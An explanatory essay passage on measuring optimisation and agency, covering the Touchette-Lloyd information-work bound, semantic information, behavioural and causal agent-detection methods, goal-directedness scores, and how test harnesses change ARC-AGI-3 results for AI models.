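Touchette and Lloyd derive an exchange rate between information and energy. They consider a controller that works in cycles, drawing heat from surroundings at a fixed temperature and turning it into work. Each bit of information it gathers lets it draw at most kT ln 2 more heat than the best controller that gathers none. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the same as in Landauer's bound.

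In the most famous example, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that reduces the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules. The exchange rate limits how much work such a demon could get from its observations. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that physicists have since obtained similar limits for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

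This conversion between information and energy is real, but it applies only to work done with heat. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their theorem doesn't rely on any principles of physics, and that the link to energy holds only where entropy corresponds to heat. The conversion doesn't apply, for example, when someone learns the combination of a safe and uses it to open the door.

### One bit that unlocks half a million

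Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reports that the answer is "arbitrarily many", although a natural guess would be one.

The proof uses a lock. An action consists of a message and a guess at a password. If the guess is right, the lock copies the message into a target region of the world, and otherwise it leaves the target unchanged. The amount of optimisation is how much we could learn about a randomly chosen goal by looking at the target afterwards.

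Suppose the password is a single random bit and the message is a million bits long. Someone who has to guess the password succeeds half the time, and so controls about half a million bits on average, while someone who sees it controls all one million. Observing one bit therefore adds control of about half a million more, and a longer message would make the gain as large as we like. With a 20-bit password, a guesser would control only about one bit on average, so seeing the password would add control of almost the whole million.

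This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, although it looks like a violation. Suppose the target starts out random, so that writing a fixed message into it removes a million bits of entropy. The blind maximum covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be the one the blind controller always enters, and in that case the blind controller also removes a million bits. With a one-bit password, the theorem therefore allows a sighted controller to remove up to 1,000,001 bits, and it removes only a million.

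We usually want to compare sighted and blind controllers that face the same uncertainty about the password, but the theorem doesn't limit the difference between them. In the theorem's accounting, the million bits come from what the lock makes possible, and the observer adds at most one more. This accounting is consistent, but it doesn't let us use information to measure the observer's power.

The lock also explains the village idiot's success with the abandoned bank account. His ten letters contain about 47 bits of information, but what they let him do depends on the account. He also has to know that the letters are a password and which bank to try. dr s asks what else someone would need to know and what the unlocking would require, using a model in which the whole world is a string of bits.

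The string changes according to reversible rules, so its total entropy never changes and nothing can simply erase a bit. Even the simplest lock has to swap a message with the target's old contents, because copying the message over them would destroy them. The lock also uses up two "fuel" bits, one known to be 0 and the other known to be 1, and can't rely on their values again.

If an orderly million-bit message swaps places with a random target, the randomness moves to where the message used to be. At room temperature, erasing it would release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat. That minimum depends on the length of the message and would be the same whether the password were one bit or twenty. The model therefore accounts for the resources the lock uses, but it doesn't determine whether they belong to the person who knows the password or to the bank.

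### From entropy to goals

Researchers in agent foundations are interested in the theorem because it implies that a system must have information about its environment if it removes more entropy than any blind controller could. But how much we can infer depends on how we test the system.

In an example from *Proof Explained*, the environment is a random string of five binary digits. If the controller enters the same string, the environment becomes 00000, and otherwise it doesn't change. A blind controller, which sees none of the digits, can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. Another controller sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. It reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. This is 1.17 bits more than the blind maximum, so we can infer that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, though it actually has 4.

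If we test the controller only on strings that end in 1, it always succeeds and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so we can infer that it has at least 3 bits of information. If a wrong guess also scrambles the string, the blind maximum falls to zero, and we can infer from the same test that the controller has at least 4 bits, which is the correct figure. The controller is unchanged, but its information is easier to detect when mistakes do more damage.

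A controller can also lower entropy without succeeding. Suppose our original controller can leave the switch alone, flip it or jam it halfway, where the switch does nothing. The controller can make the result certain by jamming the switch without looking, so the blind maximum is now at least 1 bit. A controller that always gets the switch into position 1 also removes 1 bit, so the theorem no longer shows that it looked. It must have looked, however, because neither leaving the switch alone nor flipping it gives position 1 from both starting positions.

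*Proof Explained* discusses whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility. Replacing entropy with utility doesn't work. A sighted controller's expected gain is an average over pairs of starting states and actions, and at least one pair must do as well as the average. A blind controller that starts in that state and always takes that action gains at least as much. The most a blind controller can gain is therefore also a limit on a sighted controller's expected gain, and information doesn't raise that limit.

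A 2026 extension of the theorem measures how far the results are from a goal, and compares controllers that face the same starting conditions. For the switch, we can define the penalty as the negative base-two logarithm of the chance of success, averaged over the two starting positions. A blind controller does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to flip the switch. It succeeds half the time from either position, so its penalty is 1 bit. A controller that always succeeds has a penalty of zero, and the extension correctly implies that it has at least 1 bit of information about the switch. For controllers that sometimes fail, the inequality needs a correction term, so a one-bit reduction in the penalty no longer simply corresponds to one bit of information.

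According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg had earlier extended the original analysis from entropy to more general costs. These extensions make the theorem more relevant to agents, but they still start with a controller, its available actions and the system it acts on.

### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert define semantic information as the information a system needs to keep existing, so they don't have to choose a goal. To find it, they scramble the correlations between a system's state and its environment, then compare how well the system persists with and without them. This differs from output randomisation, which replaces the signals a system sends.

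Suppose a squirrel has buried its nuts under one of four trees, each equally likely, and remembers which. Its memory contains 2 bits of information about where the nuts are. We scramble the memory by making the remembered tree independent of the real one, while keeping the squirrel and the nuts. The squirrel now looks under the right tree only one time in four, and we assume it starves if it looks under the wrong one.

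Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by how low the system's entropy stays. Suppose for simplicity that a living squirrel's body has one possible state and a dead one has 1,024 equally likely states of decay. If the squirrel's memory is intact, it survives and its body's entropy is zero. If the memory is scrambled, the entropy is about 8.3 bits, so 2 bits of information prevent about 8.3 bits of entropy. The food makes this possible, much as the lock let one bit control many.

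Not all information matters in this way. If the squirrel also remembers whether a distant pond is frozen, it has a third bit of information about its environment. Scrambling only that bit wouldn't affect the squirrel's survival, so the bit isn't semantic. Most of the information a rock's surface carries about the weather isn't semantic either, because the rock would last just as long without it.

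More body fat can lower the value of the squirrel's information, whereas the king's wealth raised his optimisation power. If the squirrel has enough fat to search under all four trees before it starves, scrambling its memory does no harm, so the same 2 bits have no value for its survival. The result also depends on when we check whether the squirrel is alive, because even a thin one would survive the first hour.

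The method doesn't fit every optimiser, since some pursue goals that don't help them survive. A Pacific salmon uses information to find the river where it spawns and then dies. That information has no survival value for the salmon once it reaches the river.

We also have to decide what belongs to the system before we scramble anything. If we treat the buried nuts as part of the squirrel's environment, its memory of the tree provides 2 bits of semantic information. If we treat them as part of the squirrel, as we do its body fat, the correlation between memory and nuts lies inside the system. Scrambling the system's correlations with its environment then leaves the memory accurate, so the squirrel still finds its nuts and we no longer count the 2 bits.

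## Experiments that search for the boundary or change the tools

We had to draw a line between the squirrel and its nuts before measuring anything, which is the circularity Demski objected to. Several researchers have instead tried to identify agents by a fixed procedure, using a record of behaviour or a series of experiments. If a procedure always picked out the same part of a room as the optimiser, we could measure that part and count everything else as its resources.

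### A rule or a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can explain the same system in different ways. We use the laws of physics to predict where a stone will fall, but we usually predict what a person will do from what they want and believe. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal it pursues. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the right temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

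The calculation starts with even odds, then compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system did:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and D is the same average over a list of possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square ahead. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. There were only four goals, one for each balloon, and the calculation allowed an agent to make some bad moves.

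When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

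The result depends heavily on what is on the lists. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. For the same moves, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if agents could change goals, but about a trillion to one in favour of a device if each agent had to keep a single goal. After 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92 per cent chance of a device. Neither a rule nor a goal predicted those moves well, but the calculation included no other option.

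Orseau and colleagues simplify by assuming "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. Applying their formulas to the planner and the strong machine shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the only possible goals are to have all twelve switches on or all twelve off. If the system is the planner alone, its output is "on" or "off". A rule and a goal then predict its commands equally well, so the probability that it is an agent stays at one half however long we watch.

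If the system is the planner and the machine together, its output is a whole row of switches. At first, the device calculation gives each of the 4,096 possible rows the same probability. The agent calculation gives the full row a probability of about one quarter, because there is a 1/2 chance that the goal is "all on" and, averaged over every level of competence, a 1/2 chance that the agent achieves its goal. After we see one full row, the odds are about 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent. The procedure therefore doesn't find the boundary, and moving the boundary changes the result. The machine's battery doesn't appear in either calculation because it is neither an input nor an output.

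Orseau and colleagues also consider a list of every rule that a computer could follow. One of these rules is to run a planning program on a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding that program to the description. This puts a fixed upper limit on the odds in favour of an agent, no matter how long it is watched. They suggest avoiding this by giving less weight to rules that take a long time to compute.

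### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug someone chose for the job. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake such a rock for an agent. They also point out that the method has trouble with systems that choose only once between two options, as it did with our planner. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

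Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30 per cent if it chooses left. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns about the change and starts choosing left, that is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

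The procedure uses two kinds of variable, events and mechanisms. Events include which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanisms determine how each event depends on earlier ones. Here they are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual position of the cheese. We change one mechanism at a time, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether that one responds. The mouse's rule responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, but the ice doesn't respond to anything, so the mouse is the agent.

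A further test distinguishes an agent's goal from its means. If we stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice. This shows that its position was only a means to its goal, the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents know about. The researchers apply the procedure to examples by reasoning, not measurement, so their results support the logic of the method more than its practicality.

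The method gives sensible results for simple tools. A carpenter who knew that a hammer had gone soft would pick up a different one, but the hammer wouldn't change if the nails were replaced with screws, so the hammer is outside the agent. A battery is too, because its voltage doesn't depend on what the voltage achieves. Our planner isn't an agent either, because it would still send "on" if we rewired its machine so that "on" turned every switch off. This is true in both rooms, so the method at least classifies the two identical planners the same way.

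A thermostat fails the test for the same reason. It would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted into a cooler. But if its designers had known about the conversion, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program usually isn't an agent once its training has finished, because it no longer adapts, but the training process is. The boundary can therefore extend back in time to include design work, which was hard to account for when we measured Deep Blue.

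Tools that adapt are harder to classify. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a person and a robot make separate decisions in pursuit of the same goal, and the procedure mistakenly labels them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues present this as a failure they hope to fix. As it stands, the method would place a helpful enough robot inside its owner's boundary but leave a hammer outside.

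The answer also depends on which variables we list at the start. If we leave out the mouse's choice and record only where it ends up, the procedure labels its position as the decision, so the ice becomes part of the agent. If we keep the choice but leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence. They advise choosing variables that we can clearly measure and change, but they offer no procedure for choosing them. They also say that the level of detail may affect whether we find any agents at all.

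One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a learning program with two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents, since the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for a high rating. A less detailed diagram contains one agent, which aims for reward. The researchers regard both diagrams as accurate. So the procedure can find a boundary within a given diagram, but it can't choose between diagrams.

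### How well a goal predicts behaviour

There is also some arbitrariness in deciding which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that we can draw essentially the same model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the earlier procedure finds an agent only if we include them. Their measure of goal-directedness doesn't need these labels, and it gives a score instead of a yes or no. The formula is:

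score = largest average of Σ [log q(d) − log (1/n)], summed over all decisions d

Here d is the system's decision, n is the number of options it had, and q(d) is the probability of that decision as predicted from the goal. As with the mouse and the cheese, we keep the level of success that gives the best predictions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and 30 per cent of the time wind blows the program one square up from where it would have landed. The program earns 10 points for the goal and loses 10 for the cliff and 1 for any other square.

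In the first experiment, random moves replaced some of the moves of a program that otherwise made the best ones. The goal its designers gave it scored 2.4 in natural logarithms at a randomness setting of 10 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and close to zero at 90 per cent. A neural network also searched for whichever goal best predicted the program's moves, and at 10 per cent that goal scored 26.1. A goal found this way can therefore predict a program's behaviour much better than the one its designers gave it.

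Next, they had the program always make the best moves, but extended the goal from one square to four.

| Length of goal in squares | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly fell as the goal got bigger, then rose slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more ways of behaving succeed when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted this behaviour well. With a one-square goal, the network's result was lower than the score for the actual goal, which illustrates their warning that the search may miss the best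 explanation.

Better equipment could lower a system's score. If the program had a longer arm that could touch the goal from several squares away, more routes would succeed, so success would be worth fewer bits. Getting a taco was worth fewer bits in Berkeley for the same reason.

In other cases, equipment outside the decision hardly affects the score until it fails completely. Suppose a robot always turns towards its target when it could turn either way, but its battery is so unreliable that the robot reaches the target only one time in a thousand. If it never gets there when it turns the other way, the goal still predicts its choice perfectly, so it scores the maximum of 1 bit. If the battery is completely dead, neither choice affects the result and the robot scores zero.

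The measure doesn't locate the decision, because we have to specify the decisions and the possible targets ourselves. We could score every possible set of decisions and keep the highest-scoring one, but this would favour large sets, because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions. For example, it would favour the planner and its machine over the planner alone.

The choice of target matters just as much. Any system that doesn't act randomly can get the maximum score if we say its goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if we don't measure the goal it is really pursuing. They treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't prove that a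 system has no goal.

The score can also change with the situations a system meets. Two programs might behave identically almost everywhere but turn different ways at the start, and then spend their time in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues note that the two programs' scores could differ by any amount. They suggest that looking inside a system might eventually identify its goals more reliably, which is close to what Filan wanted from a definition of optimisation.

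### What a system could have done

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from capability. It compares how well a language model does on a task with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. Full use scores 1 and random behaviour scores 0. In one task, a model builds a tower from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

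Suppose random choices would give a tower of 10 centimetres. A model that could build a tower of 30 centimetres builds one of 25. It has gained 15 of the 20 centimetres available above chance, so it scores 0.75. With a better measuring tool, the model could reach 50 centimetres and builds 40. It has now gained 30 of the 40 centimetres available above chance, so its score is still 0.75, even though the tool has improved the tower.

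This works because we included the tool when we worked out what the model could do. If we had forgotten it, we would have thought the model could reach only 30 centimetres, and a 40-centimetre tower would have scored 1.5. A score above 1 is a useful warning that we have underestimated what the system can do. But a model that uses an overlooked tool poorly might still score below 1, and we wouldn't notice the mistake. We no longer have to decide whether the tool is part of the model, as long as we list everything the model can use.

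More experiments wouldn't necessarily remove the need for these decisions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes conditions under which behavioural experiments could, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer has to see everything relevant and be able to design new environments. The agent has to pursue its goal optimally, including in every new environment. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Even where they do hold, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the agent before putting it in the environments.

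*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to derive the boundary from physics. One condition is that the environment can affect the inside of the system only through the variables at the system's boundary. Another is that the description must keep the distinctions the system needs for its work. For example, a description of a robot that sorts red blocks from blue ones can't record only how many blocks the robot has seen.

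These conditions rule out some careless boundaries. For example, we couldn't put a robot's circuits inside and its battery outside while ignoring the wire between them, because the battery affects the circuits through that wire. But we could make the wire part of the boundary and leave the battery outside, or put both inside. Under the proposal, boundaries depend on scale, so there is no guarantee that a single boundary will suit every purpose.

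### One model and two harnesses

We can also keep a system the same, change its tools and measure the difference. Tests of AI models do this when they change the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how much the player completes and how few actions it needs.

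Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. ARC Prize uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It also publishes the Provider Adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

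OpenAI had already argued that the features it uses in its own products make the test fairer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its argument has some force, since the people who set the human baseline didn't forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replies that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

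The two headline figures for Astra also used different reasoning settings. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 percentage points. The higher-scoring run, which used the Provider Adapter, also cost less ($17,332 compared with $26,098), so extra spending doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that equipment outside the model can make a large difference, so anyone reporting a score needs to state which harness it includes.

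We can't tell from these results how much of the 98.6 per cent to credit to the model. Raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where there is little room left to improve. Changing the harness adds 61.5 points with no reasoning effort and 35.9 with maximum effort. As with the planner and its machine, how much each one adds depends on the other. We also can't remove the harness to measure the model by itself, because without one the model couldn't see the game or make a move.
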